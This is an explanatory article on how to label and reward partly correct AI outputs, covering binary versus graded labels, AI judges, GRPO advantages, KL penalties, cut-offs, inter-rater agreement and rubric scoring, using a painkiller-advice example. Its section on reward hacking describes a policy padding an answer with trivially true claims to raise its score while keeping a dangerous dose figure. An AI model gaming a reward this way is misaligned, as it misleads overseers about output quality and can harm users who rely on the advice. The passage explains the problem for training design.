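# Labelling and rewarding partly correct AI outputs

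## What partly correct outputs are and how labels train a model

A partly correct output is an AI system's answer, program or other product that meets some of the requirements for a good answer and fails others, or meets one of them only to a degree. Such outputs are a problem for people who train language models, the systems behind chatbots, because much of that training relies on judgements of the model's outputs. A person or another model reads an answer and labels it. A binary label has two values, such as correct or incorrect. A graded label has more, such as a mark from 1 to 5 or the share of its tests that a program passes. A training procedure then makes answers with good labels more likely. The labeller has to choose a label even when an answer is half right, and that choice affects what the model learns.

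Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to take an ordinary painkiller for a sore back, and the reply makes ten claims. Eight are right, including what the drug treats, its common side effects and a warning that some cold remedies contain the same ingredient. One is imprecise because it advises another dose "after a few hours", whereas the drug's leaflet gives a minimum gap. The last gives a maximum daily dose that is too high. A labeller could defensibly label this reply in several ways, each of which would train a different model. The labeller could mark the whole reply incorrect, because a reader who follows it may come to harm. Other options are to give it 0.8 for eight correct claims out of ten, to give it 0.85 by counting the imprecise claim as half right, or to give it a high mark for accuracy and a low one for safety.

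The wrong maximum dose is a realistic error. In *Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025), researchers asked three chatbots for maximum safe doses of local anaesthetics in ten short cases, and ChatGPT gave an unsafe figure in nine. Those models are now old. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* (2026) reports better results from a comparison of 276 chatbot replies for patients with diabetes. Of these replies, 77% fully followed the clinical guideline, 12% partly followed it, and 11% conflicted with it or gave unsafe advice.

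### Kinds of partial correctness

The painkiller answer mixes true claims with false ones, which is the easiest kind of partly correct output to measure. *FActScore* (Min and colleagues, 2023) introduced a standard measure for it. The method splits a text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information, checks each against a source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports. It scores facts rather than sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences at the time mixed supported and unsupported facts. As *OpenFActScore* (2025) states, the measure assumes that support is never debatable and that every fact has equal weight. Neither assumption fits the painkiller answer well. Whether the leaflet supports "after a few hours" is debatable, and the wrong maximum dose lowers the score by a tenth, as much as a mistake about the colour of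 the packet would.

That claim about the gap between doses is imprecise. Splitting the text into smaller pieces does not help, because this is a single claim that is correct to a degree.

An incomplete answer contains nothing false but leaves out something the reader needs. FActScore does not measure completeness, so a model that writes fewer facts, or often declines to answer, can score higher. Medical graders tend to mark completeness separately from correctness. In *Accuracy and Safety of ChatGPT-3.5 in Assessing Over-the-Counter Medication Use During Pregnancy*, the answers on 77% of 87 medicines earned the top mark for correctness, but only 44% earned the top mark for completeness. *Assessing the Accuracy of ChatGPT in Answering Questions* uses a scale with a separate level for "correct but incomplete", and between 5.3% and 15.8% of the replies fell into it, depending on model and language.

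Other outputs pass the usual check as fully correct. A model can reach the right number in a maths problem through faulty steps, and a program can pass every test but fail on an input that no test covers. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, point out that rewards for maths usually ignore the intermediate steps and that sets of tests are inherently incomplete, so both kinds of output get full marks. A text can also mislead as a whole even when every claim in it is true. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph on Dick Hanley that has a FActScore of 100% but mixes facts about an American football figure with facts about a swimmer of the same name.

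Outputs can also be partly safe, such as a reply to a risky request that gives sensible help but includes one dangerous detail. Accuracy does not fully determine safety. In the Ramadan comparison, 91% of replies got the highest safety rating and 11% were in the lowest accuracy class, so at least a few replies must have broken the guideline and still got the highest safety rating.

### What else a middle score can mean

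In all the cases so far, the answer itself is partly good. An answer that is entirely right or entirely wrong can also get a score of 0.5.

AI judges, language models that grade another model's output, now do much of the labelling, but they may be unsure and do not always give the same response the same score. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), researchers had AI judges rate each response ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score. A judge that returns 1 on half its runs and 0 on the other half averages 0.5, however correct the answer is.

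Raters may disagree even when each is quite sure. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) examines marks for essays in the Thai bar exam. On one contested answer, all six raters (three examiners and three AI judges) noticed the same missing citation. One examiner put the answer in a low band, the other two put it in a high one, and the AI judges chose the middle. The marking rules did not cover answers of that kind. Averaging the three examiners' marks would produce a middling mark that none of them gave. Disagreement may well be worst where it matters most. In the study of medicines in pregnancy, Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) was 0.42 for correctness and only 0.25 for safety.

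Or the question may be ambiguous. "Is this dose safe?" has one answer for a healthy adult and perhaps another for a patient with liver disease. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, model what happens when raters must pick a single option although several seem reasonable to them. Let $\theta$ be the distribution, across raters, of the sets of options that each rater finds reasonable. Lapses of attention distort it (a matrix $E$), and then the forced choice does (a matrix $F$), so that the recorded ratings follow

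$$O = F(E\theta).$$

Even without lapses, two extreme cases can produce the same ratings. In one, half the raters find only "yes" reasonable and half find only "no" reasonable. In the other, every rater finds both reasonable and picks at random. The recorded ratings are 50% "yes" in both cases. Letting raters tick every option they find reasonable would distinguish them. The difference matters in practice. On a dataset of toxic comments, the AI judge that looked best under the usual forced-choice validation performed 34% worse than the one that Guerdan and colleagues' approach selected. Clearer definitions are only a partial solution. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) notes that they can settle which of a term's several meanings applies and still leave its boundary fuzzy.

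A 0.5 for a half-right answer and a 0.5 for a judgement that could go either way need to be handled differently. Rechecking the half-right answer would return 0.5 again, so the remaining work is to record which half failed and decide how much credit the other half deserves. For the uncertain judgement, better evidence would move the label to 0 or 1, so it makes sense to get that evidence before training on the label. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) describes one way to do this, in which a fast AI judge scores everything and passes its low-confidence cases to a second judge. In the bar exam case, more raters would only measure the split more exactly, and settling it requires somebody to decide which reading the marking rules should adopt. An ambiguous question needs rewriting. If a dataset stores only the 0.5, nobody can tell from it which of these repairs is needed.

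### From label to training signal

Developers use labels to train a model in three main ways. The simplest is filtering, also known as rejection sampling. The developer samples several answers to each question, keeps those with good labels and fine-tunes the model on them, which means training it further to reproduce them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, included a method that kept the answers whose final result was correct. DeepSeek later used rejection sampling on a larger scale for its R1 model, in a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 samples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Open-ended answers have no final result to compare, so one of the comparison methods in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) scored eight responses to each prompt by their share of correct claims and kept the highest-scoring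 one. The graded score still becomes a yes or no, because an answer is either included in the training set or left out. If the painkiller answer is the best of its eight, the whole answer is included and the model learns the wrong maximum too.

A reward model is a second model that developers train on human or AI judgements to predict a score for any output, including outputs that nobody has labelled. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses marked "safe" or "unsafe", a binary label for the whole response, and the helpfulness model on pairs of answers. Training on pairs usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns comparisons into scores. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled. The developers averaged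 the four judgements and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1, which left 66,000 pairs. This filter treats uncertainty about which answer is better as if it were a small difference in quality, because when the judgements of a pair conflict, the average difference is near zero and the pair is removed along with pairs of equally good answers.

DeepSeek has since moved towards AI judges. For general tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a judge that scores each answer against a rubric, which is a list of written criteria specific to the prompt. For tasks that are hard to check, the company had stopped using conventional reward models by *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the model being trained judged its own answers.

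In the third route, reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs $y$ for a prompt $x$, receives a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ for each, and changes to raise that reward. The reward often comes from a reward model or an AI judge. The model being trained is called a policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is a distribution over the outputs it may produce for a prompt, with parameters $\theta$. A binary label becomes a reward of 0 or 1, and partial credit is any reward between the lowest and the highest.

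Reinforcement learning can push a policy away from bad answers as well as towards good ones, and by different amounts. *DeepSeekMath* compared it with an online form of filtering, which samples answers from the current policy, reinforces every correct one equally and ignores the incorrect ones. On a small model of 1.3 billion parameters, reinforcement learning with scores from a reward model did better. This is weak evidence that graded signals help, because reinforcement learning also penalised wrong answers, while filtering did not. The reward model had learned from right-or-wrong labels.

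### The group-relative advantage

The reinforcement learning in that comparison was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has since become a common choice for training language models. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ answers (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 for R1) and converts each reward into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma}, \quad \text{where } m = \frac{r_1 + \dots + r_G}{G} \text{ and } \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{(r_1 - m)^2 + \dots + (r_G - m)^2}{G}}.$$

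To compute an answer's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from the answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update tends to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. PPO, an older algorithm, trains another network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward; GRPO uses the group mean instead. In GRPO's basic form, every token (a word or piece of a word) gets the advantage of the whole answer.

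A model might give eight answers to the painkiller question: two with all ten claims right, two with eight right like the example, two with six and two with four. The table gives each answer's advantage under a reward equal to the share of right claims and under an all-or-nothing reward.

| Claims right | Graded reward | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 1.0 | +1.34 | 1 | +1.73 |
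| 8 of 10 | 0.8 | +0.45 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.6 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.4 | −1.34 | 0 | −0.58 |

The choice of reward changes the sign of the update for the painkiller answer. Under the graded reward, the answer scores above the group mean of 0.7, so the update reinforces all of it, including the wrong maximum dose. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the update discourages the whole answer, including its eight correct claims, exactly as much as it discourages an answer with six errors.

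The effect of the same label also changes as the policy improves. Once six of the eight answers are perfect and two score 0.8, the mean is 0.95 and those two get an advantage of −1.73. They would get the same advantage with a reward of 0, because dividing by $\sigma$ cancels the distance between the rewards when a group contains only two values. Partial credit does make a difference in versions that skip the division, such as the one in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. There the two answers would get −0.15 with partial credit and −0.75 without it.

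If all the rewards in a group are equal, $\sigma$ is zero and the group contributes nothing. Bay and Yearick (2026) work this out for binary rewards in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. With $k$ correct answers out of $G$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which also scales the update. It is 0.5 for an even split of eight, 0.33 for one success in eight, and zero for no successes. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, all the rewards in a group are equal with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, which is about 66% at a 5% success rate and eight samples. Bay and Yearick put the average of this probability at 44% across the 215,608 problems of the Big-Math dataset.

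Graded rewards should produce fewer groups in which every answer gets the same score, provided that the judge gives a range of scores. AI judges often do not, and the repeated-rating study found that their high scores led to frequent ties. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that when most answers in a group share a score, their advantages shrink towards zero, however many of them were wrong.

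The formula also shows how a half-right answer differs from an undecided judge. If eight equally mediocre answers each receive a reward of 0.5, the policy doesn't change. If a judge that cannot tell whether they are right tosses a coin for each one, it typically gives four rewards of 1 and four of 0, which produce advantages of +1 and −1. These are, on average, the largest advantages a group with binary rewards can have, even though the judge's choices contain no information. Their effects should cancel out over many groups, unless the judge's guesses depend on something irrelevant, such as length or a confident tone, which the policy would then learn to produce.

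### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. It is possible because the reward is nearly always a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants. Suppose the reward is the share of claims that are right. A policy could add ten trivially true sentences to the painkiller answer and raise its score from 8 out of 10 to 18 out of 20 without correcting the dangerous figure. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because it feared reward hacking. It used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of training, because longer use could lead to hacking.

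A common safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Chen and colleagues write the objective, which training should make as large as possible, as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

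Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part, and $\beta$ sets the price of parting. With a fixed reference, the best possible policy for this objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Under the best policy, each answer's probability is its starting probability times a factor that depends only on its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives a fully right answer 10% of the time, a half-right one 60% and a wrong one 30%, and $\beta = 0.5$. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the best policy gives them 28%, 61% and 11% of the time. Without partial credit, so that half-right answers also earn 0, it gives them 45%, 37% and 18% of the time. Partial credit therefore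 reduces wrong answers further but leaves half-right ones about as common as they were in the starting model.

Under a binary reward, the probabilities of all answers that earn a 1 grow by the same factor, so their relative proportions stay the same as in the starting model. Chen and colleagues rely on the penalty in roughly this way, to make answers with errors less likely and preserve the starting model's correct ones.

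In practice, developers often depart from the formula. The coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for R1, where the developers also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited only drift since the last replacement. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO puts it directly in the training objective and keeps it out of the advantages. Some developers omit it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), scores improved after enough training without the penalty, while some scores got clearly worse with it. The test set and the reward both used rubrics, so part of the gain could be a closer fit to the grading.

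## Choosing between a yes-or-no label, a graded scale and several labels

A labeller could record the painkiller answer, with its eight right claims, one imprecise one and one dangerous one, in at least four ways.

| Scheme | Label | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | Incorrect | Something in the answer falls short | The eight right claims, and how serious the fault is |
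| Five levels | 2, 3 or 4 | A rough overall judgement | Whether the answer has many small faults or one bad one |
| Share of claims correct | 0.8 | How common the faults are | Their seriousness, and anything the answer left out |
| Separate labels | Accuracy 3 of 5, completeness 4 of 5, unsafe | Which quality failed | Which claim failed, and how much each quality should count |

The five-level label is ordinal, meaning its levels have an order but the step from 2 to 3 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. Other ordinal scales include the 0–7 marks for mathematical proofs, severity levels for unsafe replies, and "slightly better" or "much better" in comparisons of two answers. The last row of the table shows multiple labels, which take longer to produce and require someone to decide how to combine them.

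A labeller who marks every claim as right or wrong can later work out the share of correct claims and the all-or-nothing label, but nobody can recover the marks from either of those. Whether marking every claim is worth the extra effort depends on how much information a coarser label loses and how reliably people can mark individual claims.

### What a cut-off costs

A cut-off is the level at which a graded judgement becomes a binary one. If quality follows a normal distribution, the cost of a cut-off has a simple formula. Let $X$ be an output's true quality, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the label $B$ be 1 when $X$ is above the cut-off $c$ and 0 otherwise. A share $p$ of outputs passes, so the standard deviation of $B$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The covariance of $X$ and $B$ is

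$$\int_c^\infty x\,\varphi(x)\,dx = \varphi(c),$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve. Dividing by the standard deviations gives the correlation between the label and the quality:

$$\mathrm{corr}(X,B) = \frac{\varphi(c)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

For a cut at the median, the correlation between the label and quality is 0.399 / 0.5, or about 0.80. If something else, such as users' satisfaction, rises in a straight line with quality, its correlation with the label is about 0.80 times its correlation with quality. The square of this factor is 0.64, so 100 binary labels reveal a weak relationship about as well as 64 graded ones. *Methodological Considerations in the Recruitment and Analysis of Schizotypy Samples*, a psychology article, gives a similar estimate, that a median split is like losing a third of the data.

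A yes-or-no label loses more information the further its cutoff is from the mean, a result that *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* credits to the statistician Jacob Cohen. For a normal distribution, a cutoff one standard deviation above the mean passes 16% of outputs, and the label keeps 44% of the information. At two standard deviations, 2% pass and the label keeps 13%. An all-or-nothing label on a hard task has a similarly extreme cutoff, because hardly any outputs are free of faults. Adding levels quickly reduces the loss, with three well-placed levels keeping 81% of the information and five keeping 92%.

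All this assumes that the grades contain no errors. Reliability is the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences in quality, rather than from the rater's mood or reading of the scale. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* gives the standard formula, in which the observed correlation between two measures equals the true correlation times the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Grades with reliability $R$ therefore keep a share $R$ of the information about quality. If $R$ is below about 0.64, an error-free median split carries more information than the grades.

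Binary labels also contain errors. If raters flip a fraction $e$ of the labels at random, the information is multiplied by a further $(1-2e)^2$, so a median split keeps 52% with 5% of labels flipped and 41% with 10%. Applying the cut-off to noisy grades that already exist always loses information, because it keeps only $0.64R$ instead of $R$. In this model, a binary label is better only when people answer the yes-or-no question more reliably than they use the scale.

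The errors may also be mostly of one kind. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models judge 600 answers to very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer provided. The judges were 96.5% accurate on average, although the reference labels came partly from the judges' own consensus. On 124 items where nearly all the judges agreed, every error by GPT-5.5 rejected a right answer and every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted a wrong one. If used to provide rewards, those two models would push a policy in different directions despite their similar accuracy.

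Raters can also agree more on some parts of a scale than on others. Nunes, Trappenberg and Alda (2020), in *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation*, studied a 0–10 score for how well patients with bipolar disorder respond to lithium. In their data, 59 raters at 18 sites scored twelve written cases. The sites' average ratings ran from 7.2 to 9.1 for a case with a consensus score of 9, and from 1 to 7.5 for a case with a consensus score of 5. Raters agreed much more about what counted as an excellent response than about what counted as a middling one. Nunes and colleagues found that, once they added enough noise, splitting the scale at 7 preserved more information about the consensus than using the raw score.

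That finding is partly due to how they added the noise. They put the same number of random ratings into each true category, and the two broad categories held more real ratings than most of the eleven narrow ones, so the noise diluted them less. Merging levels of the same data cannot create information. The site averages are better evidence for a binary label here, because they show that raters can find one boundary but not the middle.

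### How a cut-off can reverse a ranking

Suppose model A always scores 3 out of 5, while model B scores 5 half the time and 1 the other half. Both have a mean score of 3.

| | Mean grade | Pass rate, cut-off at 3 | Pass rate, cut-off at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 100% | 0% |
| Model B | 3 | 50% | 50% |

Model A wins with the lower cut-off and model B wins with the higher one, although the grades themselves don't change. Comparing mean grades still involves a choice, because a mean treats the levels as equally spaced. If a 1 stands for an answer that could poison someone, the drop from 3 to 1 probably matters more than the rise from 3 to 5, and A is the better model. B is the better model for brainstorming, where a user discards the bad ideas and keeps the good ones.

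Changing the scale also changed a ranking of AI judges. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) had six judges mark AI agents' plans for calling a series of software tools. The judges gave 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria, and the researchers ranked them by how closely their marks matched those of a fixed scoring program. QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B came first and second. After the researchers turned every 0.5 into 0 or 1, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.4 led, and the new order had almost no correlation with the old one.

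Much of that reversal is an artefact of how the researchers converted verdicts of 0.5. They moved each one to whichever side the program's score was on, so it always counted as correct. GPT-5.4 gave 0.5 in 28% of its verdicts and gained 12 points, whereas GPT-OSS-120B gave it in 14% and gained 8. A fixed rule, such as "only 1 passes", would not have counted every 0.5 as correct, though it might still have changed the order.

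### Evidence on the number of levels

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students and six AI judges scored 150 items on all three scales, 25 from each of six benchmarks. The benchmarks ranged from judging whether two sentences mean the same thing to rating summaries and chatbot replies. The researchers compared the average human score with the average AI score using an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls when one set is consistently higher.

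Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. This is weak evidence for preferring 0–5, and the best scale varied by task: agreement was highest on 0–100 for sentence similarity and on 0–10 for chatbot replies. The task made far more difference than the scale. On 0–5 alone, agreement ranged from 0.52 for chatbot replies to 0.91 for sentence similarity. Raters could give fractions on every scale, so the experiment varied the range of numbers but didn't limit how many levels they could use, and it had no yes-or-no condition.

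Vaugrante and Hagendorff used newer judges and got a somewhat different answer. They compared the judges' ratings of how positive or toxic a sentence was with average ratings from 10 to 15 people. After conversion to a 1–7 scale, the average error was 0.44 points for the finer scales (0–1 with two decimals and 0–100) and 0.55 for the coarser ones (1–7 and −3 to 3). Much of the extra error came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which judges rated sentences as more toxic than people did.

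Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, found the same weakness. Toxicity runs from none to a great deal, so a negative value has no clear meaning, and the models seemed to read 0 as "not toxic" even where it marked the middle of the scale. A scale for harm should therefore use its lowest number for "no harm" and avoid negative numbers.

Jo and colleagues tested 16 scale designs on five models, changing one feature at a time: the number of points, whether the scale had negative values, or whether the model could give fractions. They converted all scores to a common range and divided it into thirds. Changing one feature moved about 20% of texts into a different third. For toxicity scores, it moved 29% to 40%. Detailed scoring criteria did not help. So a cut-off that works on a 1–5 scale may fail at the corresponding point on a 0–10 scale, and a developer who changes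 scales has to set the cut-off again.

### Evidence on yes-or-no judgements

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, compared two ways of grading with an AI judge. In the overall method, the judge reads the marking guide once and gives a single grade. In the item method, it answers a separate yes-or-no question about each required element, and a program adds up the answers. The researchers measured how far each method's grades were from expert grades on average, as a percentage of the scale.

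One test used 48 answers to biology questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 required items. As a judge, GPT-4.1 had an error of 12.0% when it gave an overall grade and 14.4% when it graded the items. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, grading the items cut the error from 26.3% to 15.5%. Two other small models also improved, though by less than the margin of error. On 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA through a supplier's software, all five models did better with the overall grade. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to apply many criteria at once. If so, today's stronger judges should need item lists less, at least when the lists are short.

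A graded label can easily mix up partial compliance with disagreement between raters, as another of their test sets shows. Three people had each marked replies to harmful requests as 0 or 1, and the researchers added the marks to make a 0–3 scale and took the middle values to mean partial compliance. But a 2 could equally mean that two people found the reply plainly harmful and the third disagreed. A judge's low error on this scale is therefore weak evidence that it can grade partial harm.

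Those experiments concern grading alone. In *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained policies on both binary and soft (graded) rewards. They used a 7-billion-parameter model and college exam questions with expert-written reference answers. A judge decided whether the policy's final answer matched the reference. The binary reward was the judge's verdict, and the soft reward was the probability that the judge assigned to "correct". They also tried simple word matching, where the binary reward depended on whether the reference appeared in the answer and the soft reward depended on how many words the two shared.

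The table gives the percentage of exam questions each policy got right after training, for three reinforcement learning algorithms and a judge that the researchers trained themselves.

| Algorithm | Judge, binary | Judge, soft | Word matching, binary | Word overlap, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 27.3 | 31.2 | 24.2 | 20.3 |
| REINFORCE++ | 29.1 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 21.4 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 30.0 | 26.3 | 16.6 |

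The soft reward helped with two algorithms and made no difference with the third. With a larger, ready-made judge, it helped with the same two but did worse than the binary reward with REINFORCE++ (28.8% against 30.3%). On school mathematics, where it is easy to see whether an answer matches the reference, binary and soft rewards from a judge stayed within a point of each other. Word overlap did worse than the binary check every time, probably because a right answer that includes some explanation shares a smaller proportion of its words with the reference.

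The judge's soft reward measures doubt about a yes-or-no question, not how much of an answer is correct. The judge was instructed to reject anything that did not match exactly, so it should have given a reward near 0 to an answer it was sure was half right. The experiment supports training the policy on this soft reward when matches are hard to judge, but it offers little evidence about how much reward a half-right answer should get. The experiment's only truly graded measure, word overlap, did harm because it measured the wrong thing.

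*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company Nvidia, makes the most direct case for binary labels. It argues that people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, especially when rating a single quality, and that "concise or not" is easier to settle than "concise or very concise". The researchers therefore gave each answer several yes-or-no labels. A language model extracted principles, such as "accuracy of information" or "code readability", from human reviewers' written comments on about 40,000 pairs of answers, and noted whether the answer fulfilled each one. The researchers kept a principle only if the other reviewers of the same answer had raised something similar, which cut the number of principles from 1.2 million to about 100,000.

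Researchers trained a reward model to predict "yes" or "no" for a given answer and principle, and compared it with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, the yes-or-no model scored 83.6% and the Bradley-Terry model scored 78.5%. On the harder JudgeBench, they scored 76.3% and 68.9%, respectively.

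The yes-or-no format accounts for the smaller part of the gain, since a version trained on yes-or-no labels for one principle, helpfulness, scored 79.9% and 71.4%. Most of the gain came with the variety of named principles, and some of that came from telling the model at test time which principle applied. When the researchers instead gave the full model "accuracy of information" as the principle for every test item, its JudgeBench score fell to 70.9%. They did not train a version with graded labels for each principle, which would test their argument.

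They also removed every principle that the language model had marked as "partially" fulfilled, 13.8% of the total, because "partially" could mean 10% or 90%. For the painkiller answer, a verdict of "partially" on accuracy would be removed from the training data, while a "no" on safe dosing would stay. Removing the partial verdicts is reasonable if other labels cover what is lost, but it means the reward model never trains on cases where a quality is partly present.

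### Piloting a scale

None of these results tells a developer how well a particular scale will work for a particular task, but a small pilot can. It starts with anchors, which are written descriptions of what each level means. For the accuracy of medical answers they might read:

| Level | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every claim is right and exact |
| 4 | A claim is imprecise, but a reader would still act correctly |
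| 3 | One claim is wrong in a way that would change what a reader does |
| 2 | Several claims are wrong in that way |
| 1 | The main advice is wrong |

The painkiller answer gets a 3 for its maximum dose. A rater who thinks "after a few hours" would lead people to take the next tablet too early would give it a 2. The anchors do not determine which score is correct, and it is better to discover this after labelling a hundred answers than a hundred thousand. Safety could have its own yes-or-no question, such as "Does the answer state a maximum dose above the one in the leaflet?" Raters can check this against the leaflet, so it is a good candidate for a binary label.

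Next, two raters grade the same outputs without seeing each other's grades. The sample should include plenty of borderline cases, since raters will agree on the easy ones whatever the scale. Simple percentage agreement is misleading when one grade is very common, and it treats a near miss like a complete contradiction. Weighted kappa corrects for both:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}.$$

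Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of outputs that the first rater graded $i$ and the second graded $j$. The share expected by chance, $e_{ij}$, is the share the first rater graded $i$ times the share the second graded $j$. The weight $w_{ij}$ is 0 when the two grades match and grows with the distance between them.

For example, a table by Verma and colleagues gives the percentage of verdicts in each combination for two of their judges, which were given the correct tool calls.

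| | GPT-OSS-120B: 0 | GPT-OSS-120B: 0.5 | GPT-OSS-120B: 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B: 0 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| QwQ-32B: 0.5 | 1.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 | 16.5 |
| QwQ-32B: 1 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 76.3 | 81.1 |
| Total | 3.0 | 15.5 | 81.5 | 100 |

Suppose a one-step difference in grade has a weight of 0.5 and a two-step difference has a weight of 1. The judges were one step apart on 11.4% of verdicts and two steps apart on 0.7%, so their weighted disagreement is 0.5 × 11.4 + 0.7 = 6.4%. To find the disagreement expected by chance, we multiply the row and column totals for each cell. The cell for grades 0.5 and 1, for instance, is 16.5% of 81.5%, or 13.4%. By chance, the judges would be one step apart on 26.9% of verdicts and two steps apart on 4.4%, a weighted disagreement of 0.5 × 26.9 + 4.4 = 17.8%. Weighted kappa is 1 − 6.4/17.8, or 0.64.

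The same table shows how the cut-off affects agreement. If only a 1 passes, the judges agree on 90% of verdicts, and ordinary kappa is 0.67. If 0.5 also passes, they agree on 97%, but kappa drops to about 0.47, because when nearly everything passes, chance alone would produce 95% agreement. The stricter cut-off gives the more dependable label here, although its raw agreement is lower.

With squared distances as weights, kappa is 0.68. This version of kappa is close to an intraclass correlation, so a developer can roughly compare it with the break-even reliability of 0.64, though these grades are far from normally distributed. Two AI judges may also share a mistake, so high agreement doesn't make the grades right. About 95% of this pair's disagreements involved a 0.5, so the anchor for the middle level needs work. After it is rewritten, the raters should grade a new sample, because they will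 remember how they settled the old one.

The pilot can test several schemes, such as a yes-or-no question and the five-level scale, on the same outputs. Jo and colleagues advise checking whether the main findings hold on a second scale. With any scheme, storing each rater's original grade and the version of the anchors used lets the developer move the cut-off later without paying for new labels.

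That freedom is easy to abuse. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, warns that results can change with the cut-off. According to the guide, splitting at the median or another percentile fixed in advance introduces no bias, but trying several cut-offs and keeping the one with the most striking result does. With grades like those of models A and B, a developer could make either model win by choosing the cut-off after seeing the grades.

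## Scoring an answer against a rubric and adding up the criteria

A rubric replaces one hard judgement with many small ones, such as whether the painkiller answer gives the leaflet's maximum dose and whether it lists the common side effects. Each verdict is yes or no, but adding them up gives a graded score. The developer needs an aggregation rule to turn the verdicts into one reward. This rule determines how far success on one criterion can make up for failure on another, which is known as compensation.

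HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion covers one expectation, such as factual accuracy or sending the patient to a doctor when necessary, and carries positive or negative points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the scoring. Points run from −10 to 10, and an AI judge decides whether each criterion is true of the answer. If $w_i$ is the number of points and $s_i$ is 1 for a true criterion and 0 otherwise, the score is

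$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}.$$

Criteria with negative points describe faults. They lower the top of the fraction but don't appear in the bottom, so a perfect answer scores 1 and a bad one can score below 0. A small rubric for the painkiller question might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | True of the painkiller answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the leaflet's maximum daily dose | +8 | No |
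| Gives the minimum gap between doses | +5 | No |
| Warns that some cold remedies contain the same ingredient | +5 | Yes |
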